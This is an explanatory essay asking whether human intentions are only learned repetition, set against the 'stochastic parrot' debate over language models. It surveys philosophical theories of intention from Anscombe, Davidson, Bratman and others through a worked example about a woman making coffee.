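# What an Intention Is, and Whether Human Intentions Are Only Learned Repetition

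## The question and the terms it needs

An intention is what a person has when she is set on doing something, or when she does something on purpose. Courts and friends treat a man who broke a window by accident differently from one who meant to break it. The word has also come up in recent arguments about language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many people deny that such a system can intend anything, because it only repeats what its makers trained it to do. Others answer that upbringing and experience train human beings too, which raises the question of whether human intentions are anything more than learned repetition.

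The best-known source for the denial is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). It describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data, using probabilities about how they combine but "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". (Stochastic means random, or following a probability distribution.) A person who speaks wants to get something across and keeps a rough picture of what her listener knows. According to the paper, a language model does neither, so its text has no communicative intent behind it. Emily Bender, the linguist who coined the phrase, told Tech Brew in 2021 that people think the computer has told them something when it "just reproduced the patterns".

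On 4 December 2022, four days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023) reports the tweet and Bender's response. She said that people want so badly to believe the models are intelligent that they take themselves as the point of reference and "devalue that to match what the language model can do".

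The tweet contains no argument, but other writers have supplied two. *Cognitive Romanticism* (2025), the abstract of a conference talk, argues for a lower view of humans. It claims that most human thought is rote and imitative, and that people go on repeating patterns they neither question nor understand, but it offers no measurements. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues for a higher view of the machine. Evolution shaped the brain for survival and reproduction, and on one theory, predictive coding, the brain learns by constantly predicting what the senses will deliver next. Yet a person adding numbers thinks about steps such as carrying the one, not about reproduction or prediction. By the same reasoning, a model that learned by predicting text may do something quite unlike text prediction inside. Bender's complaint about devaluing people applies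 to the conference talk but not to the blog post.

### One person, two mornings

Ruth drinks coffee every morning. On Sunday evening she finds the coffee tin empty. She has a train at seven the next day and decides to have coffee before it, so she buys beans at a shop that is open late and sets her alarm ten minutes early to leave time for grinding. On Monday she gets up and makes the coffee. On Thursday she has no train to catch and hasn't planned to make coffee. She walks into the kitchen thinking about a phone call, grinds the beans, pours the coffee, and notices the cup only when it is already in her hand.

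The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three ways of speaking about intention, all of which apply to Ruth's coffee. On Sunday Ruth intends to make coffee in the morning. She buys the beans with the intention of making it. On Monday she makes it intentionally. Philosophers disagree about what unites these uses and whether an intention is a state of mind, though most now think it is. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, an intention controls conduct, is not readily reconsidered, and leads to further reasoning about means. For example, once Ruth has decided on Sunday evening to make coffee, she does not keep reconsidering the decision, and she works out where to get beans and when to wake up.

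A desire inclines a person towards an outcome but, unlike an intention, does not settle what she will do. When the alarm rings, Ruth can keenly want both to have coffee and to stay in bed, while knowing that she cannot do both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to want something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Someone can have that disposition and never act on it, as when she craves a mango but has none in the house and will not go out for one. Bratman holds that even a person's strongest desire falls short of an intention, because it need not commit her to act. He also holds that it is irrational to intend two things that one believes cannot both happen, whereas Ruth is not irrational for wanting both coffee and sleep.

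A habit is a disposition, built by repetition, to do something when a familiar cue appears, whatever the outcome is now worth. Habit therefore differs from desire. A woman who stutters is disposed to stutter, but it would be absurd to conclude that she wants to, which is why the theory of desire just given mentions what a person believes her actions will bring about. Suppose Ruth's doctor tells her on Wednesday to give up coffee, and she agrees. If she still finds herself holding a full cup on Thursday, she probably made it out of habit. If she stops at the grinder, her behaviour depended on what she expected it to bring about and how much she now wanted that. Psychologists call this goal-directed action. Experimenters test for it using outcome devaluation, in which they make a reward unwanted after training and check whether the trained action stops.

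Without the doctor, it is hard to tell whether Ruth acted intentionally on Thursday. A person can do something intentionally without thinking about it, as when she waves her arm on purpose without having planned to. If someone had asked Ruth at the grinder why she was grinding beans, she would have said at once that she was making coffee. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe treated being open to that sort of "Why?" as a mark of intentional action. But an onlooker would see the same movements whether Ruth was acting to get coffee or only responding to the kitchen.

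### Intention and intentionality

Philosophers use "intentionality" for something much broader than intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of minds and mental states to be about things, or to stand for them. Ruth's belief that the tin is empty, her hope that the train will be on time, and her intention to make coffee all have intentionality. The intention also helps produce action in a way that the belief and the hope do not.

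Some things are about something only because people use them that way. The word "coffee" on Ruth's shopping list stands for coffee because English speakers, including Ruth, use it to mean coffee. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. Her thought that she is out of coffee seems to be about coffee without anyone interpreting it, which would make its intentionality original. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes the same distinction but uses "intrinsic" instead of "original". Keshet's example is a thermometer that shows 22°C. The reading is about the temperature for the people who built the device and read it. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, whereas a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there is none has made a mistake. Keshet groups language models with the thermometer, drawing partly on John Searle's 1980 argument that following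 rules for symbols does not amount to understanding them.

An intention has to be about the thing its owner means to do, so a system with no aboutness of its own could have no intention of its own. But beliefs are about things too, so a researcher who found a state inside a network that really was about coffee would still have to show that the network intended to do anything. Bender, Gebru and colleagues deny that language models have either meaning or communicative intent, and evidence that the models do have meaning would not by itself show that they have intent.

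### How animals and language models learn

A hungry rat wandering around a cage presses a lever by chance and gets a food pellet. It becomes a little more likely to press the lever again. In a common textbook rule for this process, V is the strength of the rat's tendency to press, and r is the reward that follows. After each press, V changes to V + α(r − V), where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. If V starts at 0, a pellet is worth 1 and α is 0.2, V rises to 0.2, then 0.36, then about 0.49. The steps shrink as V approaches r, and V falls again if the experimenter stops the pellets. In the brain, a system that releases the chemical dopamine is central to this kind of learning. The rule describes how the tendency grows, but not what the rat has learned. The rat's behavior during training would look the same whether it had only linked the sight of the lever to pressing,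 or had learned that pressing brings food and pressed because it wanted food.

Some philosophers would object to any contrast between wanting a thing and having learned through reward. Timothy Schroeder holds that to desire an outcome just is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Three Faces of Desire* gives the reasoning that if being rewarded, in the ordinary sense, means being given something one desires, then a scientific theory of reward will also reveal what desire is. On this view, "Ruth makes coffee because reward trained her" and "Ruth makes coffee because she wants it" are compatible explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the view also allows a creature unable by nature to move or feel to have desires, if it could represent things and learn in the right way, which most people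 find hard to accept.

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They cut a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feed passages to a neural network, which gives every possible next token a probability. The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The usual measure of error is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the right token. If the text is "she poured herself a cup of coffee" and the network gives "coffee" a probability of 0.25, the error is about 1.39; at 0.5 it falls to about 0.69. As Keshet explains, the network always works from the true preceding text during this training. It builds on its own output only in use, when a sampling step draws each new token from the probabilities. Developers usually then train the model by reward.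 People or automatic checks score whole answers or finished tasks, and the procedure makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. This is closer to the rat and the lever than prediction is. The models of 2021, such as BERT and GPT-3, were trained only to predict text, and Keshet's account covers only that kind of training.

### Three claims in one sentence

"Humans only repeat their training too" can mean that human intentions result from learning (the origin claim) or that they work as cue-triggered repetition of trained responses (the mechanism claim). People usually say it to argue that human intentions do not differ in kind from what a trained machine has (the comparison claim).

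Ruth's Monday shows how the origin claim could be true and the mechanism claim false. Thirst isn't learned, but we can grant for the sake of argument that she learned everything that went into that coffee, including a taste for a bitter drink and the use of clocks and timetables. Even so, if the kettle breaks, she boils the water in a saucepan, which she has never done for coffee before. If the railway cancels her train overnight, she reads the message when the alarm rings and goes back to sleep. She has rehearsed neither response, and both follow from what she expects and wants. By contrast, if she makes coffee on Thursday despite her decision to give it up, both claims fit her behaviour.

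A defender of the mechanism claim can reply that the saucepan is also a trained response, set off because the broken kettle resembles other broken things that Ruth has worked around. That may be so, but if every new combination of old learning counts as repetition, then all behaviour does, and the mechanism claim reduces to the origin claim. A version worth testing has to rule out some behaviour. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) formulates such a version for machines, the "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis", according to which what a model does can ultimately be explained by which tokens occur together, surface patterns of syntax and similar symbolic regularities. The paper tests models on tasks resembling invented languages, where success would be hard to explain in those terms. We would need an equally definite hypothesis about people before we could call them parrots in an interesting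 sense.

Critics of machines also often infer how a model works from how it was trained. Bender, Gebru and colleagues say that a model's text cannot have been grounded in communicative intent "because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener". They add that the machine lacks the ability to share thoughts, but the quoted reason concerns only what the model learned from. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) rejects an inference of the same form, arguing that learning from strings of words does not show that a model can represent only strings, just as children who learn language from sound are not confined to representing sound. This objection removes one argument against the models but is not evidence in their favour. For such evidence, Astral Codex Ten cites research at the AI company Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers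 found that the network represents the relevant quantities as helical shapes in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the shapes. Nobody could have inferred this from the training objective, but the result is narrow, since keeping track of the length of a line is far from having an aim.

The comparison claim needs more premises than the other two. Even if everything Ruth does is trained repetition, nothing follows about a machine unless the machine works in the same way and no remaining difference (such as a body that needs water, or original intentionality) bears on whether something has intentions. Bolhuis and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, deny that models and humans work in the same way when it comes to language. In their view, human language rests on an internal system that generates hierarchical thought structures, and infants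 can build syntactic structures without any relevant input, while models analyse strings of words by probability and need enormous amounts of data. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* replies that the brain is probabilistic too, and that children also face a continuous stream of input with no structure marked in it. This dispute is about grammar and applies to intention only by analogy.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) describes models as learning to reason by imitating successful reasoners and then refining the process. Unlike parrots, they gain information from their own utterances, though they do so differently from human reasoners. People and models could therefore both learn by imitation and still work differently. The comparison claim could also be true even if the mechanism claim is false, because people and models might both do more than repeat. Astral Codex Ten holds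 roughly this view.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

The useful studies for the origin claim are those of what animals and people want before they have had the relevant experience, and of what hormones and early attachment contribute. An unlearned desire counts against the view that learning supplies everything. It doesn't affect the mechanism claim, because an inborn want can guide a careful plan as easily as a learned one.

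Testing the mechanism claim requires experiments that change what an outcome is worth and measure whether behaviour changes with it. Surveys and diaries can show how much of life resembles Ruth's Thursday, but not whether she would have stopped making coffee if she no longer liked it. Brain recordings and brain injuries provide evidence about what starts an action and how far to trust people's reports of their own intentions. The reliability of those reports matters because, on a morning like Thursday, Ruth's word is nearly all the evidence that she meant to make coffee.

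The comparison claim requires tests on the machines, ideally close in design to the tests on people and animals. An experiment might show that a model drops a course of action once the result has lost its value, as Ruth does when she stops at the grinder because of her doctor's advice. The claim also requires philosophical argument, because whether something that has never been thirsty can intend to make coffee depends on what an intention is.

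## What philosophers say an intention is

A theory of intention has to explain why we use one word for Ruth's plan on Sunday, her purpose in buying the beans and her deliberate coffee-making on Monday. Few philosophers think these uses share a word by coincidence, as the river and money uses of "bank" do. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* (1957) began the modern debate, thought it implausible that the word was ambiguous. She wrote that if we feel tempted to speak of different senses, this suggests we are "pretty much in the dark" about the concept. Melamed (2020) describes this as her conviction that the uses have a single meaning.

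Most theories take one use as basic and explain the others by it. If intending is basic, an intention is a state of mind, and Ruth acts intentionally when that state produces her action in the right way. We can then ask whether the state was present on Thursday, when she made coffee while thinking about a phone call. If intentional action is basic, Ruth's intention on Sunday is something like an early stage of making coffee. Whether she acted intentionally on Thursday then depends on how her movements fit together and what she could have said about them, and there might have been no separate state in her head to find.

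### Anscombe's question

Anscombe starts from intentional action, which she defines as action to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. She identifies that sense largely by looking at answers that show the question does not apply. One is "I didn't know I was doing that." Another is that the person knew only because she noticed, as when a woman learns from her neighbour's glance that she is humming. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" gives a cause the speaker knows without investigating, but not a reason for acting. The question still applies when the answer is "For no particular reason", but Anscombe argues that if nobody ever had any other answer, there would be no such thing as intentional action.

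An action is intentional only under some descriptions. *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) gives the example of Oedipus, who intentionally struck a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally struck his father. The entry also explains how asking "Why?" puts the descriptions in order. In Anscombe's own example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, pumps to fill a house's water supply, and fills the supply to poison the people inside. Each answer redescribes what he is already doing and gives the intention with which he does the previous thing. Further answers can describe things he has not yet begun, so the same question covers all three uses of the word "intention".

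Millgram (2026) points out in *The Intention of Intention* that the man cannot add just anything to the chain, because he must see each step as a way of bringing about the next. Someone who says he is going upstairs to get a camera that he knows is in the basement has not explained why he is going upstairs. The man hopes that killing these people, who run the government, will lead to a utopia, but he doesn't understand how it would, so on Millgram's reading bringing about a utopia is not part of what he is doing.

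Anscombe also holds that a person knows what she is doing intentionally without observing it. Ruth does not have to look at her hands to know that she is grinding coffee. Anscombe compares a man's shopping list with a list that a detective makes while following him round the shop. If the detective's list does not match the basket, the mistake is in the list, but if the shopper's list does not match, the mistake is in what he bought. Ruth's knowledge of what she is doing is like the shopper's list because it sets the standard her action has to meet.

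Many readers have doubted that there is such knowledge. *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff* (Newstead, 2009) reports that critics have called the claim both confused and false. The best-known counterexample comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson. A man writes on a pad, trying to make ten carbon copies at once, and doubts that he is pressing hard enough. If all ten come out, he made ten copies intentionally, yet he did not know he was doing it. Anscombe's defenders save the claim by reducing how much the man has to know. They reply that he did know he was making ten copies, because a person can be making something without being sure that it will come out the first time.

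Anscombe argues that "intentional" does not refer to any extra feature that accompanies an action. Millgram reconstructs the argument with a cook who means to make a salad but is chopping the vegetables on a board that still has soap on it, and does not mean to put soap in the salad. If his intention were a separate state of mind added to his movements, it would have to pick out "making a salad" as the intended description. But then nothing about the movements would limit which description it could pick out, and the chopping might turn out to be part of his commute, or an act of enlisting in the army. Millgram doubts that this argument should persuade an opponent, and he seems to be right. A state that steers the chopping from moment to moment has to fit what the knife is doing, so it could not have just any content.

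### Davidson's two theories

When Davidson published "Actions, Reasons and Causes" in 1963, many of his colleagues thought that a reason could not be a cause. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives the example "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude". On the older view, this sentence does not cite Gilbert's decision as a cause of his kneeling. One argument for that view was that we learn about causes by induction and bring them under laws, but need neither induction nor laws to know that someone acted for a reason. Davidson (2001) recalled in *Essays on Actions and Events* that he agreed that explanations by reasons do not depend on laws, but denied that this stopped them from being causal.

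His main argument, set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, is that a person may have several reasons for doing something and act on only one of them. Suppose Ruth needs beans and would also like to see a friend who works at the shop. Either reason would make sense of her going, but she may have gone only for the beans. Davidson saw no way to explain this difference except by saying that one reason caused her to go and the other did not.

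On the 1963 theory, Ruth acts intentionally when a favourable attitude towards some kind of action and a belief that what she is doing is of that kind together cause her to do it. The attitude can be anything from an urge to a sense of duty. Mentioning the intention with which she acts only redescribes the action in terms of her reason for it, so the theory needs no separate state of intending. This is also the theory's weakness, because Ruth can have an intention before there is any action to redescribe. On Sunday evening, before she has looked for her coat, she already intends to have coffee in the morning.

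Davidson later wrote that he had expected intending to be simple to understand in terms of the other two uses, but found it the hardest of the three. By 1978 he regarded it as the basic one, and he identified an intention with an all-out judgement that an action is desirable. Ruth might judge that getting up early is desirable in so far as it gets her coffee, and undesirable in so far as it means less sleep. She can hold both judgements because they are conditional. When she judges outright that getting up early is desirable, she intends to do it, provided that she does not believe it is impossible.

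The difficulty is that people act against their judgement. A smoker may conclude that she ought to quit, then intentionally light another cigarette. Davidson said that her conclusion was only a conditional judgement about what the considerations before her favoured, and that her all-out judgement was in favour of smoking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers have accepted this. It seems possible to believe unconditionally that quitting is better and still smoke.

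### Bratman on plans

Bratman thought Davidson had neglected what people use intentions for. A person who can settle a matter in advance can decide while she has time to think, take on projects that last for months, and let other people plan around her. Plans are usually partial. On Sunday Ruth decides to have coffee before the train but leaves open which cup to use and whether to sit down while she drinks it. She fills in the details as they come up.

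Plans can play this role only if they are coherent, so Bratman adds requirements of rationality. One forbids intending two things that you believe cannot both happen. Another makes it irrational to intend an end E, believe that E requires intending some means M, and not intend M. In Bratman's later version, this second requirement forbids only the combination. If Ruth finds that she cannot have coffee without getting up at four, she can satisfy the requirement by giving up her intention to have coffee.

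Bratman has two objections to the simpler view that having decided to do something is itself a reason to do it. Such a reason would be too weak, because other reasons could outweigh it, whereas someone who intends the end without the means is making a mistake whatever the other reasons are. It would also be too strong. If Ruth foolishly decided to pay ten times the usual price for beans, her decision could be enough to make the purchase sensible. In 1987 Bratman defended his requirements by arguing that people who meet them get more of what they want in the long run. Critics answered that a practice can be beneficial over a lifetime even if following it is foolish on a particular occasion. He has since argued that coherent plans are also part of governing oneself, which is valuable apart from its results. Others regard the requirements as a myth and think that only the reasons for particular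 actions matter.

Bratman also denies that a person must intend everything she does intentionally. Suppose a woman throws a ball with each hand at two targets, knowing that a hit on either one will switch off the other. She hits the left target, and does so intentionally. If that means she intended to hit it, then she also intended to hit the right one. It would be irrational to intend two things she knew could not both happen, but she has done nothing irrational. Bratman concludes that she intended only to try for each target. Hugh McCann objected that this adds states that are like intentions but are not intentions, and that it gives "the intention with which she threw" two meanings.

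A broader difficulty is that people do many things for a reason on the spur of the moment, and it is hard to see why these must involve a plan. Bratman has allowed that people can act intentionally without having an intention. If he is right, his theory explains Ruth's Sunday well but explains much less about her Thursday.

### Intention as a kind of belief

People usually express an intention by saying what they are going to do. "I'm going to make coffee" sounds like a statement about the future, and, as the philosopher Paul Grice noticed, it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not." David Velleman explains this by treating an intention as an expectation that makes itself come true. In his account, people want to understand what they are doing. Once Ruth expects to make coffee, she has a motive to make it, because if she watered the plants instead, she would not know what she was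 doing. In later work Velleman replaced the desire for self-knowledge with an aim that operates below the level of the person's own wants.

Bratman objected that this theory gives too many beliefs the power to motivate action. Someone may expect to trip over a step or to mispronounce a word, and the expectation does not move her to do either. In his version of the theory, Kieran Setiya avoids this problem by defining an intention as a belief about what one is doing or is going to do that can itself guide and motivate one through practical thought. An expectation of tripping has no such power, so it is not an intention. But Setiya then assumes the motivating power that Velleman tried to explain.

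Both versions raise the question of what entitles a person to such a belief. When Ruth decides to get up at six, she does not first gather evidence that she will. Grice said that on theories of this kind a decision would be "a case of licensed wishful thinking". Velleman answers that Ruth has evidence once she decides, because she knows that her decisions of this sort are effective. But a man at the edge of a chasm might know that he would clear it if he believed he could, and it is doubtful that this knowledge entitles him to the belief. Setiya answers that knowing how to do something entitles a person to believe that she is doing it. This would entitle Ruth to her belief, since she knows how to get up and grind coffee, but not the man, who does not know how to jump the chasm.

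Setiya also supplied one of the hardest cases for the theory. A man recovering from paralysis is not sure whether he can clench his fist yet. He tries behind his back, under anaesthetic, and succeeds. He seems to have clenched it intentionally without believing that he was doing so. Some defenders say that he intended only to try. Conradie's master's thesis, *Towards a convincing account of intention* (2014), similarly defines an intention as a revisable favourable attitude plus a belief that one will try to act on it. This definition accounts for the man's case, but not for someone who intends to post her bills on the way to work and knows she is so forgetful that she may not even try. Setiya suggests instead that forming an intention makes a person more confident that she will act than she would otherwise be. This claim is more plausible than the original but much weaker.

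### Thompson on being under way

Michael Thompson, who works in Anscombe's tradition, denies that intending is a state at all. English speakers say "Ruth is having coffee before her train tomorrow" while Ruth is still sitting on the sofa. Thompson takes this way of talking seriously and holds that to intend to do something is already to be in progress towards doing it intentionally, however slight the progress. A person can be crossing a road even if a car hits her at the kerb, so someone can be in progress towards an action she never finishes.

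His main argument is about how we explain actions. We can say that Ruth is buying beans because she intends to make coffee in the morning, or because she is making coffee in the morning, and the second explanation seems to imply the first. We would expect this if intending is an early phase of doing. The theory also explains why intentions are to do something, whereas beliefs and hopes can be about almost anything.

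The objections come from intentions that do not look like the start of an action. A person can intend to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which needs no preparation, or intend not to be hit by a car on the way home. Buying flour and eggs for a cake seems different from beginning to bake it. In the most serious case, a man means to walk home by the shortest route but takes a wrong turn. He is no longer on that route and may now be unable to take it, but he still intends to. It is hard to say what makes his walk an attempt to take the shortest route, except that he has that aim in mind.

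### Searle's distinction

The view that intentions are states of mind has to account for actions that nobody planned. John Searle did this in 1983 by distinguishing a prior intention from an intention in action. Ruth has a prior intention when she intends to make coffee later, and an intention in action when she intends to be making it now. On Monday her prior intention leads to her intention in action, but an intention in action can also occur without a prior one. Proust (2012), in *Action*, explains that for Searle such unplanned actions are still intentional and share part of the structure of planned ones.

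Searle's distinction solved several problems for theories in which intentions cause actions, but Pacherie (2000), in *The Content of Intentions*, argues that it also raised new ones. Anyone who uses it must explain what each kind of intention represents and how a prior intention leads to an intention in action. Ruth's decision on Sunday is about coffee and a train, while whatever controls her hand on Monday must deal with the weight of the kettle. Pacherie draws on the neuroscience of movement to describe what an intention in action represents.

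Given this distinction, Ruth could have acted intentionally on Thursday without having planned to, but we can't use it to determine whether she did. Unless we have an independent way to detect an intention in action, saying she had one at the grinder is nearly the same as saying she was grinding on purpose.

### Three hard cases

A desire and a suitable belief can cause exactly the movement they recommend, as Davidson's 1963 conditions require, without the action being intentional. Philosophers call this deviant causation. For example, a thief intends to signal his confederate by shaking, and having this intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. He shakes because he intended to, but he does not shake intentionally. In Davidson's own example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and the thought of letting go unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. An all-out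 judgement, a plan or a belief about what one is going to do could also cause a fit of nerves, so the same problem arises for accounts that identify intentions with any of these.

Anscombe's test gives the right result, because the thief's honest answer to "Why are you shaking?" is that he is nervous, which is a cause and not a reason. But the test does not explain what makes the thief different from a man who shakes on purpose. Those who think intentions are causes usually appeal to guidance. If the confederate were looking away, a man shaking on purpose would shake harder or wait, while the thief's shaking would not depend on where the confederate was looking. Davidson did not think that conditions of this kind could be completed. In 1963 he had hoped for a full statement of what suffices for acting intentionally, but he later concluded that nobody could analyse the freedom to act without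 using the notion of intention itself. The case shows at least that a scientist could trace a movement back to a goal represented in someone's brain without showing that the movement was intentional.

The second case is a variation on Anscombe's pump. The man has no quarrel with the people in the house. He is paid to pump, learns that the water is poisoned, and keeps pumping. Anscombe imagines him saying that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job. In her view, this is not the sort of answer to "Why?" that makes poisoning the household one of his intentional actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disagrees, saying that he poisons them intentionally although he does not intend to. Both agree that he does not pump in order to poison anyone.

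Bratman can explain that agreement. For a man who intended to poison the household, weak poison would be a problem to solve, and he would look for more. The paid man would go on pumping and perhaps feel relieved. The 1963 theory can explain it too, because the paid man has no favourable attitude towards poisoning and so acts intentionally only under descriptions such as "pumping" and "earning my wages". Both men believe that they are poisoning the household, so a belief theory has to add that only the murderer's belief guides what he does. The case is harder for Thompson, because if intending something is the same as being engaged in doing it intentionally, he must say either that the paid man intends the deaths or that the paid man does not cause them intentionally. Surveys can establish how people ordinarily apply the word "intentionally" to such cases, but all of these philosophers need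 some distinction between what a person aims at and what she merely accepts as a side effect.

For the third case, suppose the shop has two identical bags of beans. Ruth has no reason to prefer either, and she takes the left one. A similar puzzle, named after the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, describes an ass that starves between two equal bales of hay. Davidson's 1978 theory has trouble explaining Ruth's choice. If an intention is a judgement that one option is more desirable than the alternatives, Ruth cannot intend to take the left bag, because she does not believe it is better. If an intention is only a judgement that an option is no worse than the others, she can intend to take the left bag, but the theory also lets her intend to take both when she means to buy only one.

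Eugene Chislenko, defending the stronger judgement, suggests that a person in this position can drift without intending anything until one option stands out, perhaps because Ruth's hand ends up nearer to the left bag. Drifting will not help when two options are too different to rank, such as a week in the mountains and a week by the sea, because a small advantage, such as a slightly lower price, may leave the person just as undecided. Bratman's theory handles both cases, because a person can commit to one option without judging it better than the other. Once Ruth has settled on the left bag, she stops comparing and reaches for her purse. Anscombe can accept "no particular reason" as Ruth's answer to "Why that one?", and Ruth has a better answer to "Why are you buying beans?"

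### Talk that regulates conduct

The views so far assume that when Ruth says "I intend to make coffee" she is describing something, either a state of her mind or an action in progress. Another view is that talk of intention mainly serves to regulate what people do. Ludwig Wittgenstein, who taught Anscombe, helped lead to this view. Richter (2020), in *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It*, describes how Wittgenstein turned attention from intention as an inner object to the circumstances in which people speak of it.

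Richard Moran and Martin Stone, in *Anscombe on the Expression of Intention*, observe that Anscombe's opening list begins with expressing an intention, as when someone says "I'm going for a walk," rather than with having one. Richter explains that they think this matters because a person who expresses an intention commits himself, and other people may then judge what he does as correct or mistaken. If a man says that he is happy and an hour later is sad, his mood has changed and he has made no mistake. But if he says that he is going to catch the six o'clock train and doesn't catch it, he has failed at something, unless he lied or changed his mind.

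One could go further than Moran and Stone and hold that the word "intention" names no inner state. On this view, calling an act intentional is holding the person answerable for it, and announcing an intention is inviting others to rely on it. The view accounts well for promises, courtrooms and apologies. It also explains why the man at the pump cannot escape blame by saying he intended only to earn his wages, since other people have a say in what he must answer for.

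This view fits Sunday evening less well. Ruth told nobody about the coffee, yet she went out for beans in the dark because she had settled the matter. One could reply that she was holding herself to a rule she had learned from dealing with others. But something in her still kept her to that rule between the sofa and the shop, and it looks very like the state Bratman describes. It seems better to take the more moderate position that talk of intention does regulate conduct, and that it works because people can form plans and keep to them.

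### Habits, rats and infants

The regulating view also has trouble with animals, which don't announce what they intend. Wittgenstein had called a cat's stalking of a bird the natural expression of an intention. Anscombe did not doubt that the cat had an intention, but she thought "expression" was the wrong word, and that one might as well say that a car's stalling expresses its being about to stop. In a later paper she described a bird that lands on a twig to peck at seed and is caught in sticky lime smeared there. She said that it landed on the twig intentionally but in the lime unintentionally.

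If intentional actions are those to which "Why?" applies, it is unclear how a bird can act intentionally, since no bird can answer. Moran and Stone say that human observers supply the description under which the bird's action is intentional. Martin Gustafsson objects that if only language can set the standard of success, then animal intentions are a fiction that people project onto animals. He proposes judging success by what is good for a bird of that kind. Richter thinks this requires too much biology. In his view, we can often simply see what an animal is after, as when a dog tries to eat a piece of chocolate, even though chocolate is bad for dogs.

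That is plausible for a bird that hops along a twig until it reaches the seed. It is less plausible for the rat at the lever, because its presses do not show whether it wants the food. On Davidson's 1963 theory, the rat could be acting intentionally only if it presses because it wants food and expects to get it. Davidson would have said that even then the rat was not acting intentionally, because he argued elsewhere that a creature without language has no beliefs. An infant who reaches for a toy raises the same questions, although she will later learn to answer them.

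The theories divide similarly over Ruth's Thursday coffee. She would have said at once that she was making coffee, which mostly meets Anscombe's criterion, and the belief theories do not require her to have been thinking about it. On Davidson's early theory, whether she acted intentionally depends on what caused her to grind the beans. Making the coffee after agreeing to give it up would suggest habit but not prove it. Like the smoker who lights up against her own judgement, Ruth might still have wanted what she had agreed to give up. Outcome devaluation is meant to rule out that possibility.

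None of these philosophers discussed all three cases, so most of the verdicts in the table are inferences from what they did say.

| Account | Self-knowledge | Desire | Planning | Language | Coffee made from habit | Rat pressing a lever | Infant reaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anscombe | Yes, in people | Yes | No | Only to express an intention | Intentional if Ruth knew without looking that she was making coffee | Can be intentional | Can be intentional |
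| Davidson, 1963 | No | Yes, with a belief | No | Not in the definition, but he thought belief needs it | Intentional only if wanting coffee caused it | Intentional only if it presses because it wants and expects food; he would say no | As for the rat |
| Davidson, 1978 | No | Yes, as a judgement that the action is desirable | No | As in 1963 | Intentional only if she judged outright that it was desirable | No | No |
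| Bratman | No | Yes | Yes for intending, but not for all intentional action | Not stated | Possibly intentional, but with no plan behind it | Seeks a goal at most, with no plan | As for the rat |
| Velleman | Yes, as an expectation | Yes, that the expectation come true | No | Not stated | Intentional if she expected to be making coffee and this moved her | No, unless it has beliefs about its own actions | As for the rat |
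| Setiya | Yes, as a belief or raised confidence | The belief itself motivates | No | Not stated | Intentional if her belief guided her hands | No, unless it has beliefs about its own actions | As for the rat |
| Thompson | Yes, of what is in progress | Not as a separate ingredient | No | Not stated | Intentional if she was grinding because she was making coffee | Unclear | Unclear |
| Talk that regulates conduct | Enough to answer for oneself | No | No | Yes | Intentional if she has to answer for it | No | Not yet |

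## Arguments that intention is learned behaviour, and the replies

Anscombe, Davidson and Bratman would all accept that Ruth makes coffee because she wants it. A defender of the mechanism claim thinks this explanation is at best shorthand, and that the real explanation of her movements is what happened when she made similar movements before. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner gave the best-known defence of such a view, but part of the idea is much older.

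In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts* (1748), Hume imagines a person with excellent powers of reasoning who has just arrived in the world. She sees one event follow another but cannot tell what will come next. Once she has seen flame and heat together many times, she expects heat whenever she sees a flame. Hume argues that reasoning cannot have produced this expectation. Reasoning about one circle leads to the same conclusions as surveying every circle in the universe, but nobody who had seen only one body move when another struck it could infer that all bodies do so. The expectation depends on repetition, so Hume attributes it to custom or habit, a propensity that repetition produces without any reasoning. Without custom, he adds, we would never know how to fit means to ends, and all action would stop.

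This covers much of what Ruth relies on in the kitchen. But on Hume's account, repetition gives her an expectation, not a response. She has often seen water boil over a flame, so when the kettle breaks she expects water to boil in a saucepan. To use that expectation she also needs an end, and Hume's remark about means and ends assumes that people have ends. He also says we form such beliefs by a natural instinct, as unavoidably as we feel love towards someone who has helped us, so the tendency to learn from repetition is not itself learned. Hume therefore supports a large part of the origin claim but very little of the mechanism claim.

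### Skinner on purpose

Skinner studied operant conditioning, in which consequences strengthen behaviour, as when a rat learns to press a lever for food. He called such a consequence a reinforcer. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953; online edition, B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014), he argues that explaining behaviour by a goal breaks a basic rule of science, because a goal lies in the future and the future cannot cause anything now. He says we should instead explain a man's action by the consequences that have followed similar behaviour in the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "learning histories" for an animal's past episodes of reinforcement.

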